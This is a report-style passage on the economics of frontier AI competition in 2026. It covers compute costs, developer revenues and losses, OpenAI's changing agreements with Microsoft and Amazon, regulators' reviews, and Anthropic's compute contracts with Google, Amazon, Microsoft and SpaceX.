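# Competition between frontier AI developers and the pressure from larger rivals and governments

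## Who builds the most capable models and what it costs to keep up

A frontier developer is a company whose best artificial intelligence models are among the most capable in the world. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead this small group. Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, have the computing hardware to belong to it, while several Chinese companies and the French company Mistral are further behind. These companies' main products are large language models, programs that write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves.

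Building such a model takes compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Training uses compute to set the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and the experiments that precede training use more. Serving, or inference, uses compute each time a customer sends the model a request. Many developers do not own enough compute and rent it from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some hyperscalers also sell their own models or hold shares in the developers that rent from them. Governments are both customers and regulators, and they control which chips and models may cross borders. Even a developer with an excellent model can therefore depend on a competitor for computing power and on a government for part of its market. Anthropic, for example, is much smaller than Google or the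 US government but much larger than Mistral.

### Owners and renters

Google owns more of what it needs than any other frontier developer. It designs its own chips, runs its own cloud, trains the Gemini models and can distribute them through its search engine, phone software and office programs. Pejic (2026) argued in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that these holdings will let Google keep increasing its spending on better models, and that the contest has narrowed to Google and Anthropic. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second is rather premature, given that OpenAI's revenue grew about as fast as Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026.

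SpaceX and Meta have data centres on the largest scale. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre. It has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chips that analysts use as a common unit. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Neither company has yet built a model business on that scale, and Pejic put SpaceX's Grok and Meta's Llama among the models without much influence in the market. Microsoft and Amazon own vast cloud computing businesses and work heavily with other companies' models.

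OpenAI and Anthropic have strong models and rent most of their compute. OpenAI's great asset is its audience. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reported that OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in October 2026, and that nearly 100 million people were paying for it. Anthropic has sold mainly to businesses. Sacra, which analyses company finances, counted more than 11,900 Anthropic customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months and together supplied 74 per cent of revenue. The five largest customers alone accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing even a few of them could hurt Anthropic.

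Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba has a large cloud business, while MiniMax and Z.ai are start-ups that went public in January 2026. Many Chinese developers, like the French company Mistral, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Publishing a model this way spreads it quickly but makes it harder to charge for access.

Estimates of how much compute each developer had at the end of 2025 have wide margins of error. Epoch AI put OpenAI perhaps narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, which could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, and SpaceX's AI unit was probably fifth. Much of the uncertainty arises because Google and Meta divide their machines among their own laboratories, cloud customers and other products, and outsiders have to guess how much goes to each.

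Epoch AI separately estimated OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at only about 10 to 15 per cent, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The owners of the remaining compute can choose whether to rent it to frontier developers.

### What the two largest independent developers earn

Anthropic took in $16.956 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier. These figures come from the amended prospectus for its share sale, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was about $10 billion, nearly three times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

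When customers buy access to a model through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price as revenue, while OpenAI books only the share the cloud company passes on (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). If a bank spends $100 on an Anthropic model this way, Anthropic's revenue rises by $100, and Anthropic records the cloud company's share as a cost. The same $100 spent on OpenAI products through Microsoft's cloud used to add $20 to OpenAI's revenue. It has added nothing since OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

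The amounts customers spend on the two companies' models are therefore closer than the revenue figures of $17 billion and $10 billion, though how much closer depends on how much each company sells through cloud providers. The counting method affects revenue but not profit, so operating losses are a useful second comparison. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reported operating losses of $567 million for Anthropic and $10.9 billion for OpenAI.

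The other companies that rely on selling models are far smaller. You and Bye found that Mistral, the Chinese laboratories and xAI (before SpaceX bought it) each had revenue of less than $1 billion a year at the last count, in late 2025 or 2026. China's share is larger when indirect income from cloud services and advertising is included. On that basis, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Google is hard to place in either comparison because it sells much of its business AI as part of its cloud and office products, so the income does not appear as model sales.

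### What a frontier model costs

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computing can account for most of the difference. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 49 per cent a year. At that rate, a fivefold increase in compute would raise costs about 3.4-fold.

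The trend in training costs is more certain than the dollar amounts. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the record cost of a training run over time, in 2023 prices. It rose from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates include energy and the cost of the share of the hardware's life that each run uses.

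A tenfold increase in a little over three years is only about a doubling every year, well below 3.5-fold. Missing data may explain part of the gap. Our World in Data noted in December 2026 that about half of the notable models in the database have no figure for training compute, and that many of those are the newest leading models. The highest estimate is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 940 septillion calculations (9.4 × 10²⁶). OpenAI released it in September 2026, after the latest observation on Poleg's chart, which is from July. No Anthropic model is among the top seven, which may reflect disclosure more than size. The figure of "hundreds of millions of dollars" is best treated as a minimum.

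That figure also covers only one training run, and a developer pays for much more. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three companies for which it could find enough data.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4,500m | $53m | $27m |
| Total expenses | $9,700m | $314m | $312m |
| Compute for research and training | $4,100m (42%) | $142m (45%) | $183m (59%) |
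| Compute for serving customers | $2,700m (28%) | $38m (12%) | $9m (3%) |
| Staff and everything else | $2,900m (30%) | $134m (43%) | $120m (38%) |

The figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from the documents they published when they listed their shares. Anthropic's come from press reports of projections made close to the end of the year, and Epoch AI calls its own estimates for the company somewhat speculative. Research and training was the largest category of compute spending at all three companies. For each dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent 91 cents on this compute, MiniMax about $2.70, and Z.ai nearly $6.80.

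*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, more than in all of 2025 and far above the $433 million of 2023. That was well over half of its operating expenses for the quarter. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year, and the company committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

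### Why revenue decides who can keep spending

Research and training are fixed costs, so a model costs the same to train whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Serving costs rise with use, but the developer that sells the most still has an advantage because it can spread its fixed costs over more sales.

The numbers here are illustrative and describe no actual company. Two developers each spend $12 billion a year on research and training. Serving customers costs each of them 40 cents per dollar of revenue, so 60 cents of every dollar remain to pay for the research. Leaving other costs aside:

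Profit = (1 − serving cost per dollar) × revenue − fixed cost

Break-even revenue = fixed cost ÷ (1 − serving cost per dollar) = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = $20 billion

With a fixed cost of $12 billion, a developer with $40 billion of revenue keeps $24 billion after serving costs and earns $12 billion. A developer with $10 billion of revenue keeps $6 billion and loses $6 billion, although its model may be just as good and its engineers just as thrifty. If the fixed cost doubles to $24 billion, break-even revenue rises to $40 billion, so the larger developer earns nothing and the smaller one loses $18 billion, nearly twice its revenue.

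The break-even point depends heavily on the cost of serving models. According to Epoch AI's figures for 2025, Anthropic spent 60 cents on serving per dollar of revenue. At that rate, the original break-even point would be $30 billion instead of $20 billion.

A doubling of costs is a realistic possibility. Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year, which means it doubles every six months and rises about 41 per cent a quarter. Its revenue grew only slightly faster in the third quarter, at 47 per cent. OpenAI's compute spending grows threefold a year, or about 32 per cent a quarter. Its revenue rose only 17 per cent in the second quarter, according to 孙, and then nearly 50 per cent in the third.

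The fixed cost of staying competitive depends on what a developer's rivals spend. A developer could hold its research budget flat for a year, but it would then be selling against models built with several times the compute. A company with a great deal of money can raise the break-even point for all the others by training a larger model.

The example assumes that both developers want to be at the frontier. Following the frontier is cheaper. MiniMax's spending on research compute in 2025 ran at less than a twentieth of Anthropic's, and that was enough to put models on the market and list the company's shares. A developer that accepts being somewhat behind, or that serves one country or one trade, faces a lower fixed cost than the one in the calculation, but it also has less to offer that customers will pay for.

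Prices matter as much as costs. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, based on the amended prospectus, that lower prices on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Suppose the two invented developers, with fixed costs at $12 billion, had to cut prices by a quarter while customers used the models as much as before. The larger developer's profit would drop from $12 billion to $2 billion, and the smaller one's loss would grow from $6 billion to $8.5 billion. The market leader would lose more in dollars, so cutting prices is an expensive way to compete for a company that sells only models. A company with large profits from something else, such as search advertising, can afford it much more easily.

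### Capital and the wait for data centres

A developer below break-even can keep competing only as long as others fund it. The sums are large even by the standards of heavy industry. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's collection, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, which uses roughly as much power as a million American homes, costs $38 billion before it opens. A developer with annual revenue below $1 billion would need more than 38 years of revenue to cover that.

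Such a site takes about two years to build, so someone has to order it long before anyone knows the demand. Developers take on part of this risk through compute commitments, which are contracts to buy a stated amount of compute over several years, and they must pay even if demand falls short. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, come to about $895 billion. A developer that commits to too little has to turn customers away or buy compute under short-term contracts, which Anthropic says "currently costs significantly more" than compute under long-term ones. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of this short-term compute.

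Sellers currently have the advantage over buyers. A commentary by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, summarised in June in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. Such comparisons are rough, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) similarly expected the hyperscalers to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026 and still not meet demand.

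Spending at that rate also strains the owners. In June, Epoch AI calculated that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. Google planned to raise $80 billion for its expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. Investors have funded the leading independent developers on a similar scale. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. This money does not shorten the two years, however, or give a developer the right to use machines that a rival owns.

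### How a stronger party can press a developer

Everything a developer needs from outside gives someone a hold on it. Large companies and governments have different means, and a government can use several together. Some writers call the result soft nationalisation: growing government control over private developers through contracts, rules and shareholdings, without taking them over. The main forms of pressure are these:

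- Supply of compute. An owner of chips or data centres can raise its price, serve its own models first or decline to sell. Economists speak of foreclosure when a supplier uses its control over something a rival needs to weaken that rival.
- Capital. An investor can attach conditions to its money, such as a promise to spend it on the investor's own cloud, or can stay out of the next round.
- Staff. A richer company can outbid a developer for its researchers. In a licence-and-hire deal it licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the company.
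- Prices and distribution. A company with other profits can sell models cheaply for years, or build its own assistant into phones and office software that people already use.
- Lawsuits. Even a weak case takes money and management time, and it can unsettle customers and lenders while it lasts.
- Government purchasing. A state can stop buying. In the United States a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier's product endangers security, lets an agency exclude the supplier from its systems and contracts.
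- Permission to sell. Under an export control, a company needs the government's permission before its technology goes to foreign countries or persons. For a developer with high fixed costs, losing foreign customers means spreading the same research bill over fewer sales.

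## OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft and its search for other suppliers

Microsoft has been OpenAI's investor, its main supplier of compute and a reseller of its models, and it now also competes with OpenAI. OpenAI accepted strict terms from Microsoft when it had little income and needed many chips. It has since negotiated away most of those terms, largely by promising to buy more compute.

### The exclusive contracts of 2019 and 2023

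In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed a lot of money for compute to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. It decided to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling it, because it thought that building a product, the more obvious way to earn the money, would change its focus. Microsoft (2019) added that OpenAI would move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and that the two companies would build new supercomputing technology there.

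As OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, Microsoft collected the fees for OpenAI's computing, so some of its investment could return as revenue. Exclusivity also kept other cloud companies from winning OpenAI's business by offering lower prices or more machines. OpenAI got money and a supercomputer without first having to become a software company.

Microsoft (2023) described its January 2023 investment in OpenAI as "multibillion dollar" and as its third, after those of 2019 and 2021. Azure would now run all of OpenAI's research, its products and the API through which other companies' software uses its models. Microsoft could build the models into its own products and sell access to them through Azure, so it competed with OpenAI for some customers. OpenAI (2023) emphasised that its research remained independent and that a non-profit still governed its capped-profit company. Microsoft eventually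 committed $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to a summary of Microsoft's accounts by Game Industry Library (2026).

### Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, reassured customers in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that it had a long-term agreement with OpenAI and full access to everything it needed. Two days later, Nadella announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

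More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote in a letter that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay, according to CRN's *Microsoft Prepared To Poach Hundreds Of OpenAI Employees, CTO Says*. On 21 November, Altman agreed to return under a new board.

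Salesforce, a business software company, also offered to match the pay of OpenAI's researchers. But Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and ran the data centres OpenAI used, so staff who moved to Microsoft could have continued with much the same work. This made their threat to leave believable. Microsoft sided with the staff and had its own products to protect, so its offer can hardly be called an attack on OpenAI. Still, Microsoft had helped to reverse a decision of OpenAI's board, although it was a supplier with no vote on the board.

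### How OpenAI loosened the contracts

The first large change came in January 2025 with Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX provided the equity, while Microsoft took part only as a technology partner, as Data Center Dynamics reported. Microsoft replaced its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it each new order before going elsewhere (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also "approved" OpenAI's plans to build more capacity, primarily for research and training, which suggests that OpenAI still needed its permission. In return, OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure, and its API remained exclusive to Azure.

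In October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, a reorganisation of its ownership. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Microsoft's holding became a stake of roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion. Microsoft (2025) supported the change and signed a new agreement with these main terms:

| Subject | What Microsoft kept or gained | What OpenAI gained |
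|---|---|---|
| Compute | A contract for a further $250bn of Azure services | No duty to offer new orders to Microsoft first |
| Technology | Rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI | An end to Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods by 2030 at the latest; no Microsoft rights to consumer hardware |
| Sales | API products exclusive to Azure until AGI | Other products on any cloud; API sales to US national security customers on any cloud |
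| Rivalry | Freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other companies | A limit on the compute behind any such model that uses OpenAI's technology before AGI |
| Revenue share | Payments from OpenAI until AGI | More time to make the payments |

Several of these terms depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Before the new agreement, OpenAI's board had sole authority to decide that, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Because Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted only until AGI, the board could in principle have ended them by declaring that OpenAI had achieved it. Under the new agreement, an independent panel of experts had to verify any such declaration.

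Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were the most unusual part of the arrangement. They covered the models' architecture and trained parameters, so Microsoft, OpenAI's largest cloud supplier, could use the models in products that competed with OpenAI's own. Earlier in 2025, these rights were reportedly an obstacle to OpenAI's failed attempt to buy Windsurf, a coding start-up.

OpenAI then found a second large investor among the cloud companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion, and that its cloud business, AWS, became the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. The deal changed little for Microsoft, according to a joint statement it issued with OpenAI the same day (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's Azure remained the exclusive host for "stateless" API calls, in which the model answers each request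 without keeping anything from earlier ones. This included calls that came out of OpenAI's work with Amazon. OpenAI also had to share revenue from its partnerships with other clouds, so Microsoft would earn something when its largest cloud competitor sold OpenAI's models.

The arrangement lasted two months. In an internal memo that April, OpenAI's head of revenue, Denise Dresser, said the original terms had limited the company's ability to reach business customers, Quartz reported, citing CNBC. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Azure would get new products first, unless Microsoft could not support them and chose not to. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI already had agreements with AWS and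 Google Cloud. OpenAI could therefore use the new freedom at once.

In return, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI 20 per cent of Azure's sales of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 at the same percentage, but now with a total cap. Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* cites The Information for the $38 billion figure, which neither company's announcement gives. The payments are also "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the industry, compared this wording with the February statement and concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI can no longer end the payments early by achieving AGI, and Microsoft no longer has to worry about who decides whether it has been achieved.

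By June, OpenAI and Microsoft were looking for replacements for each other. Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft was by then presenting its own frontier models.

### What OpenAI owes its suppliers

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has got very far in reducing its dependence on the other. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was roughly as much as OpenAI's revenue from all its own customers in the same quarter, so OpenAI had to use investors' money to pay other suppliers, staff and all its other costs.

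Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is rising quickly. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports from the company's annual filing that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, or about $6 billion a quarter, and was still owed $6.0 billion at the end of it. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) describes an analysis that traced about 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. If Microsoft pressed OpenAI so hard that OpenAI failed, Microsoft would lose a tenth of its sales and much of the value of its OpenAI shares.

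Amazon has joined Microsoft as a large creditor and part-owner of OpenAI. OpenAI had a $38 billion contract with AWS and agreed in February to add $100 billion over eight years. Amazon had paid its full $50 billion investment by the end of July and held roughly 5 per cent of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. Microsoft holds about five times that share for a commitment of $13 billion, so OpenAI gave up far more equity per dollar for its early funding than it did once it had other offers.

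OpenAI signed other contracts in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of compute from Oracle over roughly five years. CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, said its contracts with OpenAI were worth up to $22.4 billion. The chip maker AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares if OpenAI bought enough chips.

The headline amounts for Azure, AWS, Oracle and CoreWeave total about $710 billion. That is less than Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments, although OpenAI has other suppliers, has already paid part of the total and may have renegotiated some of it. The $710 billion equals about 14 years of revenue at the annual rate of $50 billion that OpenAI reported for the end of September. Spreading orders over several suppliers means that no single one can stop OpenAI's work by refusing to sell, but it does not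 reduce the total amount OpenAI has to pay.

### Losses and the planned share sale

OpenAI's revenue is growing faster than its losses. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports an operating loss of $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts the adjusted operating loss at $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third. OpenAI lost about $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third.

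The adjusted figures leave out the shares OpenAI gives its staff as pay, which cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese article that relays the Wall Street Journal. Including them brings the loss to $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar of revenue. This is the fairer figure to compare with Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter, and it is 24 times as large.

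OpenAI's losses differ from the cash it uses. It used only about $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter, partly because paying staff in shares costs no cash. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports a net loss of about $38.5 billion for 2025, based on audited documents. That loss is a poor measure of the $34 billion OpenAI spent. A company cannot lose more than it spends through its operations alone, so accounting charges must make up a good part of the loss.

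OpenAI also had more than $73 billion in cash and securities in the first quarter, and The Decoder judged that it did not need new capital at that point. But according to The Paypers, OpenAI projects that it will use up $85 billion in 2028 alone, more than its first-quarter reserve, even if sales double that year.

In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially sent the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, a draft registration for a share sale. A confidential filing lets a company address the regulator's comments before publishing its accounts. OpenAI gave no date or valuation and said it had announced the filing because it expected a leak. Its finance chief told the Associated Press that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets" (Fortune, 2026). Her phrase "credentializing moment" suggests that she also expected customers and partners to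 put more trust in a company whose accounts are open to inspection.

Whether those markets would welcome OpenAI is disputed. In a December commentary, Pejic, who writes about technology investing, argued that OpenAI is in a "down-round trap", a down round being a sale of shares at a lower valuation than before. Anthropic had higher revenue than OpenAI and much smaller losses, yet it went public at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion that many expected. Pejic reasons that investors would buy OpenAI only at a heavy discount, far below the $1.25 trillion it had been seeking privately. Listing at that price would raise comparatively little for data centres and damage the story of rapid growth on which OpenAI's fundraising depends. If OpenAI stays private, it cannot use the larger market now open to Anthropic.

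The argument is plausible, but the $1.25 trillion was a target. The last completed round that The Paypers describes, in March 2026, raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. A flotation at $1 trillion would disappoint OpenAI's management but would still give the March investors a gain. Pejic also blames OpenAI for putting consumers ahead of businesses, but Brockman said in November that business sales had doubled in the third quarter and now brought in more than half of revenue. A low price would hurt OpenAI most by making it harder to pay its staff. They receive billions of dollars a quarter in shares, and if the shares are worth less, OpenAI must issue more or lose people to richer rivals.

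Investors' trust in OpenAI is also less secure than it was. Landymore reported that the $50 billion annual rate OpenAI gave in October was $20 billion below the rate it had given investors a month earlier.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its competitor xAI, sued the company in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its original non-profit mission. In March 2025, a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. By spring 2026, Musk was seeking the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts and $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, payable to the non-profit rather than to himself, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. The sum was about twice OpenAI's cash reserve. Musk's grievance may be sincere, but xAI stood to benefit from anything that cost OpenAI its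 leaders or unsettled its investors. The suit also put the recapitalisation in doubt as OpenAI was preparing a share sale that depended on it.

### What the competition regulators decided

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later, its staff reported on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained shares and rights to revenue, along with some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to exclude others. The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud.

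FTC staff warned that such deals between cloud companies and AI developers could make compute and skilled engineers harder for other developers to get. The deals could also make it expensive for a developer to change supplier, and give the cloud company confidential information about a competitor. The staff report did not accuse any company of breaking the law. OpenAI's contracts contain examples of most of the risks the staff described, though its later deals with Amazon and others show that a developer with enough bargaining power can get out of exclusivity.

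Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether it could review the same three partnerships as mergers. UK law sets two conditions. First, one company must gain at least "material influence" over the other's policy, which can happen with a small minority of the shares. Second, at the time, either the target had to have UK turnover above £70 million, or the deal had to give the two companies a combined share of at least a quarter of the supply of some product or service in the UK.

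In September 2024, the CMA found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not meet the second condition, so it did not have to decide how much influence Amazon had. In November, it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

Microsoft was a harder case, and the CMA took from December 2023 to March 2025 to decide it. It concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. A move from influence to control would have counted as a new merger, and the events of November 2023 had raised the question of whether this had happened. The CMA decided that it had not, partly because the January 2025 changes had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for compute. Those changes came while the inquiry was open, but OpenAI's need for more data centres than one company would build may be enough to explain them. The CMA also cautioned that its decision was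 about jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

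## Anthropic and the competitors that supply its computing power

Anthropic took money from two competing cloud companies, Amazon and Google, while it was still small, whereas OpenAI began with one exclusive supplier and spent years adding others. Anthropic now also rents compute from Microsoft and SpaceX. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX have models that compete with Anthropic's Claude, and Amazon and Microsoft own shares in OpenAI. Many of the contract terms became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to prospective shareholders. It amended the prospectus several times before selling the shares in November.

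### How Anthropic grew

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in the company between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon used convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Google also began investing during this period.

Anthropic then grew faster than it had planned. Its annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $9 billion at the end of that year and more than $30 billion by April 2026, according to company announcements collected in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Investors valued it at $183 billion in September 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, and Cowork, a similar tool for office work, sold so well that Anthropic had to scramble for compute, according to The Information's *How Anthropic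 Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

When Anthropic took new investment, it often agreed to buy computing power as well. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Azure services. In April 2026, Amazon bought $5.0 billion of Anthropic shares, and Anthropic contracted to spend at least 22 times that amount on Amazon's cloud.

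### The main contracts

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) covers the exit terms in the October prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds the amounts and dates from the first amendment.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
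| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Same terms as Google |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | Same terms; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others, for extra Google chips | $125bn to $150bn (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payment depends on delivery, price and other conditions |

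Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses their computing power. These minimums total $276.2 billion, less than a third of all its signed commitments.

Much of the rest consists of leases on chips and buildings. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Anthropic rents nearly all the property and equipment it uses, and spent $482 million on its own in the first half of the year.

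Broadcom, which works with Google on its TPU AI chips, leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Broadcom will lend the subsidiary the rent by accepting up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash. The notes carry interest of 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent if issued while certain breaches last, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. Lenders have also put about $35 billion into a separate company that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that. Smaller suppliers include Akamai, with a deal worth about $11.6 billion over seven years, and TeraWulf, which has leased Anthropic a data centre campus in Kentucky for 20 years.

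The widely quoted $800 billion total for Anthropic's computing contracts was an outside estimate. Anthropic left the total blank in October, and readers of the prospectus added up the contracts in different ways. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave the lowest figure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, included chip leases and estimated up to $750 billion, while Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion. Anthropic replaced these estimates with its own figure of $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November.

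Anthropic could end up paying less or more than the $895.4 billion in commitments it disclosed. Contracts that include a right to terminate or depend on conditions account for about $213.8 billion of that total, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). Without them, about $680 billion remains. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside the total. If Anthropic paid for everything, the bill would exceed $1 trillion.

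### The SpaceX contract

Under the original deal, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). That fee was correct in May 2026 but is now out of date. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called the deal a 180-day lease and wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, in one of the data centres it was renting out, so it had a reason to want the machines back quickly.

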